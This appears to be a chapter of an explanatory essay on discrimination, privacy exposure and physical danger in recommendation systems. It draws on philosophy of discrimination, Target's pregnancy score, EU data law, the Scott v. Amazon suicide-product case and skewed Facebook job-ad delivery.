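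This doesn't mean that men and women should always get the same suggestions. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, imagines a hospital whose system diagnoses tumours. The tumours are malignant in 50% of cases in one group of patients and 20% in another. A perfectly accurate system will diagnose malignant tumours more often in the first group, and the hospital could equalise the rates only by misdiagnosing people. Similarly, if the film site had to suggest equal numbers of romances to men and women, both would get worse suggestions, and it is hard to see who would benefit.

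Harm is a less obvious guide when somebody has to lose. Thomsen gives the example of a university with 100 places, where a new way of ranking applicants changes whom it rejects but not how many. Thomsen argues that even if only the amount of harm matters, it still matters who is rejected, because the same rejection does more damage to people with fewer alternatives, and unequal treatment can humiliate a whole group and feed stereotypes about it. The events site usually has an easier choice, because telling a woman about a technology group doesn't take a place from a man unless the group is full.

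Some wrongs seem to involve no harm. If an employer fires a woman because he dislikes women, most people would say he wronged her, even if she never learns why and soon finds a better-paid job. Another difficulty is that any one person's contribution to an unequal society may be too small to matter. This worry is weaker for a large platform, where one setting can change what millions of people see.

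Other philosophers therefore argue that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful, either in the discriminator's attitude or in the message the act conveys. Thomsen doubts that theories about attitudes suit automated systems, which don't have mental states, but the people who run those systems do have them. If a company's managers knew that women were missing out on useful groups and gave that no weight, they would be treating women's interests as less important, however the software worked.

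### When accurate data record an injustice

Sometimes the harm begins with an injustice committed by someone else. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) distinguishes two ways in which injustice affects data. Sexist managers may give good female employees poor reviews, which makes the data inaccurate. Underfunded schools may leave their pupils with fewer skills, which accurate data will record. Better measurement can help correct the reviews, but it can't give the pupils the skills they weren't taught.

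Hellman's main example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices life insurance accurately will charge Amy more. Hellman says the insurer compounds the injustice because it uses the abuse as its reason for acting and makes the consequences worse. Hellman extends the argument to an employer who turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills her poor school never taught her. Here the employer acts on an immediate effect of the injustice rather than the injustice itself. Compounding an injustice counts against a decision but doesn't always rule it out, so the employer may still be justified in hiring someone else.

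Upbringing may partly explain why women and men differ in their taste for romances. But a suggestion to watch one rarely leaves a woman worse off, so the film site adds little to any injustice. By contrast, if women join technology groups less often partly because teachers, employers or other members have discouraged them, a site that hides the groups from women puts them at a further disadvantage.

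In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) agrees that accurate selection can be wrong, but he focuses on its future effects instead of the history behind each person's disadvantage. When opportunities follow race or sex, people start to treat these visible traits as signs of ability. Members of the disfavoured group expect rejection and invest less in their skills, which makes the stereotype more accurate. Eidelson thinks reproducing this pattern would be a problem even if an all-knowing employer chose the best candidates. His argument also weakens Schauer's analogy, because pit bulls don't change their behaviour in response to people's expectations.

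Eidelson's version is easier for a site to apply, because the site can seldom find out how much of a gap comes from past injustice but can test whether its own suggestions widen it. Hellman's version seems to fit Amy's case better. Charging her more because of her partner's violence would be troubling even if it had no effect on any wider pattern.

### The historian at the Cosmos Club

Some philosophers think a belief can be objectionable even before anyone acts on it. *Don't rush to judgment!* (Mudry, 2022) introduces the question with the case of John Hope Franklin, an African American historian. In 1995, on the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, Franklin hosted a party at the Cosmos Club in Washington, a historically white club where he was one of the first Black members. A white woman took him for an attendant, handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her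 coat. Philosophers usually add the assumption that most of the Black people at the club were staff. On that assumption, her guess was likely to be right based on the statistics alone, yet she seems to have wronged him.

Defenders of "moral encroachment" explain this by saying that moral considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs. Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, so such a belief needs stronger evidence. Renée Bolinger objects to taking such a belief for granted. Once the woman accepted that Franklin was staff, she stopped allowing for the chance that he wasn't, and guesses based on race expose the same people to such mistakes again and again. Sarah Moss argues that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics. On this view, the woman could have thought that Franklin was probably staff, but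 she couldn't have claimed to know it.

Critics reply that the fault lay in what the woman did. If most Black people at the club were staff, they say, her belief fitted the evidence, and she should have asked a polite question instead of giving an order. It would be strange if a claim needed more evidence just because believing it could hurt someone. A simpler explanation is that she reasoned badly. Franklin told her that a uniformed attendant could help, and all the attendants wore uniforms. His clothes were much better evidence than his race, and she ignored them.

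Much of this dispute doesn't matter when a recommendation system makes the guess. The events site's model produces a figure of 2.74% for a new woman, and it makes no practical difference whether we call that a belief. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, take a similar approach to software that predicts reoffending. They don't regard such tools as agents that can act wrongly, but think people can act wrongly by using them.

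Bolinger's concern about taking things for granted still applies to the design. A site that removes technology groups from women's recommendations takes for granted that no woman would be interested, whereas ranking the groups lower allows for exceptions. The engineers and managers who read the figures might also come to think of women in general as uninterested in technology. But for the system itself, the practical question is how high a probability it should require before acting.

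### How probable is probable enough

A simple rule follows from comparing the benefits with the costs. Let *p* be the probability that a user will welcome a suggestion. A welcome suggestion brings a benefit *b*, and an unwelcome one has a cost *c*. The expected value of making the suggestion is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. If making no suggestion is worth zero, the site should go ahead only when

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

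If a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, acting is justified only when the probability of success exceeds 50%. If the harm would be nine times the good, the probability must exceed 90%. This rule accounts for much of what moral encroachment is meant to explain. Ordering a guest to fetch a coat is a serious mistake, so a modest probability that a man is staff doesn't justify giving him the order.

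Mistakes on the events site usually do little harm. New men have a 6.22% chance of joining, so suggesting a group to them is justified if joining is worth at least about 15 times the annoyance of an unwanted suggestion. For new women, whose chance is 2.74%, joining must be worth at least about 35 times the annoyance. Under this rule, the site should show the groups to men but not women only if the true ratio of benefit to annoyance is between those two figures. If a good group is worth 100 times the annoyance, the site should suggest it to everyone, although men are more than twice as likely to join. For the romances, with chances of 30% and 15%, men and women should get different suggestions only if the ratio is between about 2.3 and 5.7.

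Space on the page is limited, so each suggestion pushes out another one. If the next-best suggestion has an expected value of *v*, the threshold becomes (*c* + *v*)/(*b* + *c*). Suppose joining a technology group is worth 100 points, an unwanted suggestion loses 1, and the next-best suggestion is worth 4. The threshold rises from about 1% to about 5%, and only new men are likely enough to join to meet it. When suggestions compete for space, a small difference in probability can decide what people see.

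The decision depends heavily on the values chosen for *b* and *c*. A company that counts clicks as benefits may overlook costs that fall on its users. Thomsen's point about people with fewer alternatives also applies here, because a technology group may be worth more to a woman with few other ways into the field. If joining is worth 200 points to her, the threshold in the last example falls to about 2.5%, and the site should show her the group after all.

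The rule leaves out wrongs that don't depend on mistakes, unless someone adds them separately. A pram advertisement that reveals a pregnancy does harm because the prediction was right. Amy's insurer can compound an injustice even with an accurate estimate of her risk. The rule also treats each user individually, so millions of decisions that each look sensible can add up to the pattern that worries Eidelson. A decision-maker should therefore use the threshold as a first estimate, because a suggestion that passes it may still be wrong to make, and one that falls just short may be worth making to give people a chance.

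### When a proxy does the work of race

Deleting race from the data achieves little when good proxies remain. Davies and Douglas consider the extreme case, where a model with enough data can learn what they call a perfect proxy for race, a combination of other facts so informative that adding race would change none of the predictions. A tool that uses this proxy classifies everyone exactly as a tool that uses race would. If the wrong lies in who receives harsher sentences, the two tools are equally bad. They could differ only in effects that depend on what people know or think about the tool, such as humiliation.

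Using a proxy for race may also be as disrespectful as using race itself. Davies and Douglas imagine a town called Springfield, whose residents hate everyone from neighbouring Shelbyville. Nobody in either town realises that all of Springfield is white and all of Shelbyville is Black, or that racism caused the split generations ago. Once these facts become widely known, anyone in Springfield who says they want nothing to do with Shelbyville plausibly expresses contempt for Black people, even if they don't know the facts themselves. This would be much less clear if Shelbyville were only 55% Black. Davies and Douglas likewise conclude that using a proxy everyone knows to be perfect for an oppressed racial group may be as disrespectful as using race, at least if those responsible do nothing about its effects.

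The argument doesn't show that using sex, or a proxy for it, is always wrong. If the film site may use a person's sex to suggest romance films, it may presumably also use a perfect proxy for sex. If the events site shouldn't hide technology groups from women, it also shouldn't hide them from people whose browsing identifies them as women.

Engineers need to distinguish such proxies from better evidence, because adding sex to the data may change nothing in either case. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) discusses a test from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who count a fact as a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it is linked to the protected attribute. By this test, yoga membership was a proxy for sex on the events site, but searches for programming were not.

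Hellman points out that the test misses some troubling cases. A postcode can predict loan repayment through wealth and income as well as race, so it would still be useful to a bank that already knew each borrower's race. By this test it isn't a proxy, even if the bank's use of it shuts out many Black and Latino borrowers. Other accounts define a proxy by a history of discrimination behind the link, or by an intention to use it against a group. Hellman thinks no definition will settle the matter by itself. When we call something a proxy for race, we usually want to know whether using it needs the same strong justification as using race, which depends on why we restrict the use of race.

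The legal categories don't fit these cases well either. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, argue that important types of algorithmic discrimination belong to a third category, non-direct discrimination. Davies and Douglas focus more on what a designer should do. If a model has learned a perfect proxy for race, removing race from its data may not make using the model any less wrong. Putting race back may even help, because most methods of correcting unequal results require data on which group each person belongs to.

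## Recommendations that insult, expose or endanger people

A recommendation system can treat every group of users alike and still hurt people. It can pair two items in a way that insults someone, reveal a secret to a family member, or help a person in crisis end their life. These cases mostly fall outside discrimination law, and comparing what men and women receive won't detect them. A reviewer has to consider what the recommendations themselves would mean to the people who see them.

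### A dating app and a list of sex offenders

In April 2011 Mike Ananny, a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research, was installing Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, on his Android phone. He saw that the first app in the store's list of "related" and "relevant" apps was Sex Offender Search, which helps parents find sex offenders living nearby. He wrote about it in The Atlantic, and Boing Boing's *Why does Android marketplace link apps for gay men and apps for sex offenders?* (2011) spread the story.

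Ananny considered four explanations in his account, which also appeared as Xtra Magazine's *The curious connection between apps for gay men and sex offenders*. Many people might have installed both apps, though he doubted it because the two had different audiences. An employee might have chosen the pairing. The store might have treated the apps' categories, "Social" and "Lifestyle", as similar, but those categories contained many other apps. Or software might have matched words in the apps' descriptions, but the only word they shared was "sex", which also appeared in an app about marine biology.

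Nobody established which explanation was right. The Eticas Foundation points out that outsiders couldn't check because Google didn't publish its algorithms. The case is therefore a poor example of an accurate but controversial association, since there may have been no association. If the software matched a word, the list contained no information about what users do. If many people did install both apps, that still wouldn't suggest that gay men are more likely to abuse children. People who install a lot of apps could produce such a pattern, just as heavy shoppers made unrelated products look related at Amazon.

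Users had to guess from the store's label how the apps were related. Ananny imagines a man who is unsure of his sexuality and has told nobody. The man might laugh at the pairing, but he might also decide not to install Grindr, or start to wonder whether there is some truth in the link because a supposedly objective system made it. Ananny also imagines someone who installs Sex Offender Search, sees Grindr listed beside it and cites this to relatives as evidence against gay men. That user isn't insulted and won't complain, and the gay men who are harmed may never have seen the list, so a survey of the store's customers could miss the harm.

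There was little reason to show this pairing. Ananny concedes that an absurd link can start a useful conversation, but only among people with the knowledge and confidence to argue against it. Someone looking for a dating app was unlikely to want the other app, so removing the pairing would have deprived users of almost nothing useful.

Other pairings that offend people are more useful. Someone reading about a religion may want a book by one of its critics, and Miessler's imagined shopper in Shanghai may have wanted the skin-whitening product. If a shop removed every pairing anyone could object to, it would hide much disagreement and some products customers would have chosen. It should apply a narrower test and ask whether the pairing implies something false or degrading about a group.

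To find such cases, a reviewer can start with items connected to religion, nationality, sexuality or illness and read the recommendations beside each one. The reviewer should then check where these items are themselves recommended, because different people see those recommendations. If a pairing is insulting, the shop should block only that pairing and leave both items in other lists. Removing Grindr from every list of related apps would have made it harder to find because of an insult to its own users.

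### Apple's filter for controversial pairs

A shop that sells 100,000 items and shows ten others beside each has a million pairings, which is too many for anyone to read, and they change as customers buy things. Shen, Oliveira and colleagues at Apple proposed an automatic filter in 2023 in *Identifying Controversial Pairs in Item-to-Item Recommendations*. They give the example of a shop that recommends a book about one sports team to someone reading about its biggest rival. A system that looks for similar books has good reason to pair them, since both are about the same sport and perhaps the same matches, but a fan may find the suggestion irritating.

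The researchers focus on sensitive categories of items, where a problematic pair is more likely to matter, but such pairs may be rare even there. If one pair in 1,000 is problematic, a random sample of 5,000 will contain only about five, too few to train a classifier well.

They therefore use active learning, in which engineers use a partly trained classifier to choose the examples that people label next. The engineers typically train a first classifier on a small set of labelled pairs, run it on the unlabelled ones, and pick out the hard cases, such as pairs that it gives about a 50% chance of being problematic. Human raters label those pairs, the engineers retrain the classifier, and the cycle repeats. The raters spend little time on pairs that the classifier already gets right, like a tent and a sleeping bag.

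*Relationship Classification for Context-Sensitive Relationships Between Content Items*, a patent filing by Shen, de Oliveira and Gu, describes a classifier that predicts whether a candidate item is compatible in context with a reference item. The system uses the prediction to decide whether to show the candidate. Because the two items have different roles, such a system could in principle block one item as a recommendation for the other but allow the reverse.

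Shen and colleagues report that in offline experiments, which use stored data instead of live customers, the filter removed problematic recommendations while maintaining the quality of the rest. Their summary gives no error rates, so a company that copied the method would have to measure its own. It would also need a live test to find out whether customers noticed any improvement.

Even a filter with a low error rate can remove more harmless pairings than problematic ones, because harmless pairings are so much more common. Suppose 1,000 of a shop's million pairings are problematic, and its filter catches 90% of them but also rejects 1% of the harmless ones. It will remove 900 problematic pairings and 9,990 harmless ones. That may be acceptable, since the shop can fill each gap with the next most similar item and the customer will hardly notice. But the mistakes won't be spread evenly. If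 the classifier has learned to associate gay novels with problematic pairings, those novels will lose much more than 1% of their pairings, and their authors will lose sales. The shop should check which items lose the most exposure after it turns on the filter.

The filter also depends on who does the rating. A rater who has never heard of two football clubs won't know that their fans hate each other, and a pairing that is harmless in one country can be an insult in another. The shop needs raters who know the groups concerned, and it should record how often they disagree. Where they are evenly split, the shop has to make a policy decision about whether to call the pair problematic, because the ratings don't settle it.

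Language models could do some of this work more cheaply. *QARM V2* (2026) describes a system that used two small language models to screen pairs of items before training a recommendation model on them. Given the items' titles and attributes, the language models judged whether the two were strongly related, as a fishing rod and a parasol are. They rejected over 10% of the pairs from one source and over 70% from another. But they screened for relevance, and a pair of books about rival teams would probably pass. A shop would have to use a different question, such as whether the pairing implies something degrading about a group of people, and check the answers against human ratings.

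### Target's pregnancy score

The best-known case of a shop exposing a customer involves Target, an American retail chain. Duhigg (2012) reports in the New York Times article *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* that Target's marketers asked a company statistician, Andrew Pole, whether he could identify pregnant customers, even ones who didn't want Target to know. Shopping habits are unusually flexible around the birth of a child, and birth records are usually public, so retailers contact new parents. Target wanted to reach them before other retailers did, during the second trimester.

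Pole started with women on Target's baby-shower registry who had willingly given their due dates. He looked at how their purchases changed as the date approached and found, for example, that they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. Many people buy lotion, so a single purchase reveals little, but Pole identified about 25 products whose purchases, taken together, let him give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and a rough due date. He applied the score to every regular female shopper in the national database and produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

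Target then tested advertisements on a small random sample from the list. An executive told Duhigg that some women reacted badly, so the company began to mix the baby products with things pregnant women would never buy, putting lawnmowers next to nappies to make the selection look random. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information but declined to say what was wrong. It also said it complied with all federal and state laws.

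There is good evidence that the project existed. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) recounts that Pole had described it in a 2010 conference talk, which caused no controversy. The story that made it famous is much more doubtful. In Duhigg's telling, a man complained at a Target near Minneapolis that the shop had sent his daughter, who was still at school, coupons for baby clothes and cribs. The manager apologised. When he phoned a few days later to apologise again, the father said he had since learned that she was pregnant.

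Duhigg attributes this to an employee who took part in the conversation, and he doesn't show that Pole's score had anything to do with the coupons. The essay *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), which the AI Incident Database reprints, points out that the same thing could have happened if Target had sent baby coupons at random. Some would have reached pregnant teenagers, and one of their fathers might have complained. Even if the score was responsible, we can't tell from one correct guess how often it was right.

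Eric Siegel, who organised the conference, gave Piatetsky another reason to doubt the story, saying that Target disguised its baby advertisements, so the father shouldn't have noticed them. This argument is weaker, because Target began disguising them only after some women had reacted badly, and Duhigg doesn't say whether the father's visit came before or after. Later versions of the story have changed its details. For example, an entry in the AI Incident Database places the family in Atlanta, but in Duhigg's article Atlanta is the home of a fictional shopper whom an employee made up to explain the score.

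The only accuracy figure in the article, an 87% chance of pregnancy, also comes from that fictional shopper. Piatetsky quotes the statistician Kaiser Fung, who thinks Target mixed baby coupons with other offers because many of the recipients weren't pregnant. An invented example shows why this is plausible. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 female shoppers are pregnant, and a score flags 80% of them but also 5% of the others. It would flag 2,400 pregnant women and 4,850 who aren't, so about two-thirds of the baby coupons would go to the wrong people. The score would still be a commercial success if it made coupons much more effective than a general mailing.

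A correct guess that a woman is pregnant can reveal her pregnancy to anyone who sees her mail or her screen, and the consequences may be serious if she is a teenager or has a violent partner. A wrong guess can be painful for a woman who has been trying to conceive. A guess can also become wrong after a miscarriage, and the woman may go on receiving baby advertisements for months.

The argument for the score is that babies are expensive and many women would be glad of the coupons. The executive told Duhigg that pregnant women used them as long as they didn't think Target had spied on them. But Target could already offer the discounts without guessing, because women who wanted them could join the registry. The score adds only women who haven't told the company they are pregnant, and some of them have a reason not to. Disguising the advertisements makes a relative less likely to notice, but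 the company still holds the prediction, and the woman is less likely to find out and object.

Complaints will therefore understate the problem. A reviewer could collect the lists of recommendations the site showed customers in the weeks before they joined the registry, mix them with other customers' lists, and ask people who don't know which are which to pick out the pregnant women. If they do much better than chance, the recommendations are revealing who is pregnant. The test should cover emails and the home page on shared computers, where other people are most likely to see the recommendations.

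### Other private traits, and the European rules

Ordinary behaviour can reveal many private facts besides pregnancy. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers to predict what they had disclosed in their profiles and in surveys. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model rated the gay man as more likely to be gay 88% of the time. The figure was 95% for telling Black from white Americans and 85% for Democrats from Republicans. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model mostly relied on less obvious signs.

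The 88% is the ranking score from the discussion of calibration, though people often misread it as the share of gay men whom the model could identify. It doesn't measure how many of the men with high scores are gay. Because most men are straight, a list of high scorers could still contain many straight men, for the same reason that most of the baby coupons in the invented example went to the wrong people.

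That study needed thousands of people with known traits to train on, but language models have removed this requirement. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had several models guess traits such as age, sex, income and location from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85% right on its first guess. The researchers judged the guesses against labels that people had assigned after reading the same comments, so the test shows that the model could match a careful human reader at a small fraction of the cost, but not that it could detect things no person would notice. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was, and a shop or social network could now make such guesses about all its users without building a special system.

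Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade-union membership. The ban also covers data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The exception a shop is most likely to use is explicit consent.

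The EU's Court of Justice has applied this ban to inferences. In 2022 it held that a Lithuanian authority couldn't treat the name of an official's partner as ordinary data, because the name can indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court held that the ban applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that the details customers enter when ordering medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though a customer may be buying for someone else.

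The accuracy of a company's predictions therefore doesn't affect whether Article 9 applies. A European shop that built Target's pregnancy score would almost certainly need each woman's explicit consent. It is less clear whether the rule applies when collaborative filtering leads a site to recommend prams to pregnant women without anyone calculating such a score. A broad reading of the judgments could cover much of what recommendation systems do, because many purchases are clues to something on Article 9's list.

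The Digital Services Act adds rules for advertising on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces where other businesses sell. Article 26 bans advertisements based on profiling that uses the sensitive data covered by Article 9 of the GDPR. Unlike the GDPR, it makes no exception for users who consent. Article 28 bans advertisements based on any profiling that uses the user's personal data if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Both articles exempt most small companies.

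These two bans cover only advertisements, meaning messages that someone pays the platform to promote. A marketplace breaks Article 26 if it uses a pregnancy score to decide to show a woman a pram that a manufacturer paid to promote. If nobody paid for the promotion, only the GDPR's rules apply, although the suggestion would expose her just as much. Reviewers should therefore check the legality of paid and unpaid recommendations separately, but use the same test for whether they reveal a secret.

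### The lawsuit over Amazon's pairings

The most serious cases involve physical danger. In *Scott v. Amazon.com*, four families sued Amazon after relatives aged 17 to 27 died by suicide using a toxic chemical bought on its website. The families allege that Amazon's recommendations, under headings such as "Frequently bought together", directed people who looked at the chemical to other products that would assist in a suicide. They also allege that Amazon sent these people reminder emails advertising the products.

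No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. If they are, the system may have worked as its designers intended. When customers often buy two products together, the association between them is accurate, and the data record each purchase as a success. Engineers could not detect the problem from the usual measures of accuracy or sales.

The families in *Scott v. Amazon.com* say Amazon had warnings about the chemical and didn't act on them. The Washington Supreme Court's main opinion (Whitener, 2026) records their allegations that bereaved parents had been contacting Amazon's customer service since 2018, and that Amazon deleted one-star reviews in which relatives described how people were using the product. A concurring opinion by Justice Mungia lists further allegations, including that two competing sites had stopped selling the chemical by 2020 and that Amazon's search box suggested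 adding the word "suicide" to the chemical's name. A reviewer looking for dangerous pairings should read reviews, complaints and search suggestions, and report what they find to the people who run the recommendations.

Amazon had persuaded an appeals court to dismiss the claims. That court relied on older Washington cases that treated suicide as a superseding cause, a separate act that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and a death. In the leading case, from 1930, a man killed himself after a taxi injured him, and the taxi company wasn't liable for his death. On February 19, 2026, the Washington Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal. Justice Whitener instead compared the claims to a 1971 case in which a hospital knew that a patient was at risk of suicide. The families similarly allege that Amazon knew of the danger before their relatives died.

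Whitener wrote that Amazon has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable harms of selling the chemical. Amazon had objected that there was no principled way to decide how much misuse should require a shop to stop selling a product, and that juries might end up banning well-made goods. She replied that this overstated what the court was deciding, which at this stage was only whether the families' allegations, if true, could support a claim.

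The families must still prove their factual allegations and persuade a jury that suicide was a foreseeable result of the sales, that Amazon failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the deaths. Amazon can still argue that the buyers misused the product.

The main opinion mentions the recommendations as part of the alleged sales practices, alongside what Amazon knew and its decision to keep selling. It doesn't hold that a dangerous recommendation alone is enough for liability. Justice Steven González went further in a concurring opinion, which doesn't bind other courts. "Algorithms are not neutral," he wrote, noting that Amazon had created its own to sell more products. He saw no difference between pairing these products online and putting them together on a shelf. He thought that if the families prove their case, a jury could find Amazon's conduct reckless or even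 intentional.

The comparison with a shelf is imperfect because a shopkeeper who arranges a shelf knows what is on it, whereas software can create a pairing that nobody at the company has seen. But the families say Amazon received repeated warnings. Once a manager knows about a pairing and leaves it in place, it makes little difference that software created it.

Amazon disagrees with the ruling. It offered the families condolences and said customer safety is a top priority, according to the Seattle Times report *WA Supreme Court rules lawsuit against Amazon 'suicide kits' can proceed* (Halverson, 2026). Amazon says that the chemical was not meant to be consumed and that, "like many products", it can be misused. The company restricted sales of the concentrated form to business customers in 2022 and has since banned them altogether. Washington's legislature passed its own restriction in 2025.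 The case now returns to the King County Superior Court. At least ten lawsuits, over deaths in 28 families, are under way, and those that were on hold can proceed, according to *Washington Supreme Court Allows "Suicide Kit" Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy organisation that supported the families.

Amazon's objection about misuse carries some weight against banning a product, because laboratories and manufacturers may need it, but it is a much weaker argument against removing a recommendation. A laboratory can still buy the chemical and spend a few extra seconds searching for whatever else it needs. Under the threshold rule, even a very small chance of contributing to a death outweighs that inconvenience. The same reasoning applies to the potential bomb ingredients that Amazon was listing as frequently bought together, according to a 2017 Channel 4 News report.

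In the *Electronic Privacy Information Center Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs-Petitioners*, EPIC told the court that Amazon could do more. EPIC describes how Amazon records customers' searches, clicks and time on each page, and argues that the company often knows why someone is looking at a product. It argues that a company that uses such data to increase sales shouldn't be able to say it couldn't foresee the harm. EPIC also gives examples of Amazon removing unsafe products quickly under public pressure. In 2019, a Wall Street Journal investigation identified 4,152 listings, and within hours Amazon had removed or reworded more than 2,300 of them.

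Using customers' data to protect them has its own risks, however. To work out which shoppers are suicidal, Amazon would have to infer sensitive facts about the health of everyone who visits. Many of its guesses would be wrong, and a warning on a shared screen could expose someone in the way a pram advertisement can. A shop can avoid most of these problems by blocking a dangerous pairing for all customers and showing the same crisis-line number to everyone who views the item, without guessing anything about them.

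## Job advertisements shown by sex and race

Facebook shows a job advertisement to only some of the people the employer would be happy to hire. Its software chooses them largely by predicting who will click, so advertisement delivery is a recommendation system, even though advertisers pay for the recommendations. A skewed audience matters more for a job advertisement than for a shoe advertisement, because people can't apply for a job they haven't heard of.

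Employers could once choose a male or female audience for their advertisements on Facebook. Facebook removed that option for job, housing and credit advertisements in March 2019 after settling several lawsuits, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). The audiences stayed skewed because Facebook still used software to select who saw each advertisement.

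### How a neutral advertisement gets a skewed audience

Whenever there is a space to fill on a user's screen, Meta, which owns Facebook, holds an automatic auction among the advertisements that could go there. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for each advertisement's score:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

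The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The ad with the highest total wins. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for them. They aren't shown how much it bid for each user.

Suppose an engineering firm bids $10 a click to advertise a vacancy, and the system predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Without the quality score, the advertisement is worth $0.20 in an auction for a man's attention and $0.10 in one for a woman's. If the best rival advertisement is equally likely to be worth anything between $0.08 and $0.24, the firm wins 75% of the auctions for men and 12.5% of those for women. With 1,000 auctions for each sex, the advertisement appears 750 times to men and 125 times to women, so men get 86% of the showings.

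In this example, men are twice as likely as women to click on the vacancy but six times as likely to see it. An auction can therefore exaggerate a difference in interest, even if the system has measured that difference correctly. The amount of exaggeration depends on the competing ads. If they were worth anything from nothing to $0.24, men would be only twice as likely to see the vacancy.

A skew can also appear when men and women are equally interested in a job. Suppose both have a 2% chance of clicking on the job ad, but shops compete harder for women's attention, so the best rival ad is worth between $0.12 and $0.28 when shown to a woman. The job ad still wins 75% of the auctions for men, but only 50% of those for women. Men then get 60% of the showings because they are cheaper to reach.

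### What happened to Global Witness's vacancies

The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's delivery by buying advertisements for real jobs listed on the job site Indeed, with pictures and wording that didn't suggest either sex, according to an interview with the lawyer Berty Bannor in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. In France and the Netherlands, it asked Facebook to show them only to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. For the required campaign objective, it chose one that sent the advertisements to the people Facebook thought most likely to click through to the employer's page, according to Global Witness's *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). Each advertisement ran for two days between February and April 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

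Global Witness ran similar tests in Britain, Ireland, India and South Africa. Across the six countries, men made up 90.9% of the people who saw the mechanic vacancies, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw the preschool-teacher vacancies. The table also includes some results for individual countries, taken from Ekklesia, which published the group's press release, and from Prakken d'Oliveira, a Dutch law firm.

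| Vacancy | Where | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | Six countries | 90.9% men |
| Preschool teacher | Six countries | 78.6% women |
| Mechanic | Netherlands | 96% men |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% women |
| Chef | Netherlands | 79% men |
| Psychologist | France | 12% men |
| Pilot | France | About 25% women |

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of each country's Facebook users are women. In India, women made up only 39% of the people who saw a psychologist vacancy, but far more men than women use Facebook there, so the system may still have favoured women. The Dutch results are easier to interpret, because no mix of users could explain why one vacancy was shown almost entirely to women and another almost entirely to men.

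Other tests had similar results. In an earlier British experiment, Global Witness found that 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics were men and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes an experiment with untargeted job advertisements in five European countries and concludes that Facebook relied on "gross stereotypes". Those advertisements used the masculine form of each job title and a picture related to the work, and either might have affected the result. Global Witness used neutral wording and pictures, so its results are less likely to have been affected in this way.

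Global Witness measured only who saw the vacancies, so its figures don't show whether women were less interested in the mechanic jobs, whether reaching them cost more, or whether the software's predictions about them were wrong.

### Whether the skew reflects real differences

The best defence of the system is that it responds to real differences between men and women. Fewer women train as mechanics, so perhaps fewer would click on the advertisement or qualify for the job. An employer with a small budget would then waste money by showing the advertisement to men and women equally. Three studies, now several years old, tested parts of this defence.

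In *Algorithmic Bias*, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertiser ran it in 191 countries and asked for it to be shown to both men and women. More men than women saw it, although the women who did were at least as likely to click. They traced the gap to price. Advertisers compete hard for younger women, which makes them more expensive to reach, so a system that seeks the cheapest clicks shows the advertisement to more men. The gap therefore can't be defended as an accurate reflection of lower interest among women.

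Price can't fully explain these differences, because it would skew every vacancy towards men, and the Dutch receptionist vacancy was shown mostly to women. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested the effect of an advertisement's content by running different job advertisements with the same budgets and audience settings. Any differences in delivery therefore had to come from the advertisements and Meta's handling of them. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs with taxi companies.

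In a separate test, Ali and colleagues made pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. The audiences were skewed much as they were with visible pictures, so users' reactions to the pictures can't have been the cause. The system must have predicted who would be interested from the image itself, using what it had learned from other advertisements. Its prediction may have been right on average, but it was based on a stereotype of the content and affected delivery before any woman could show interest.

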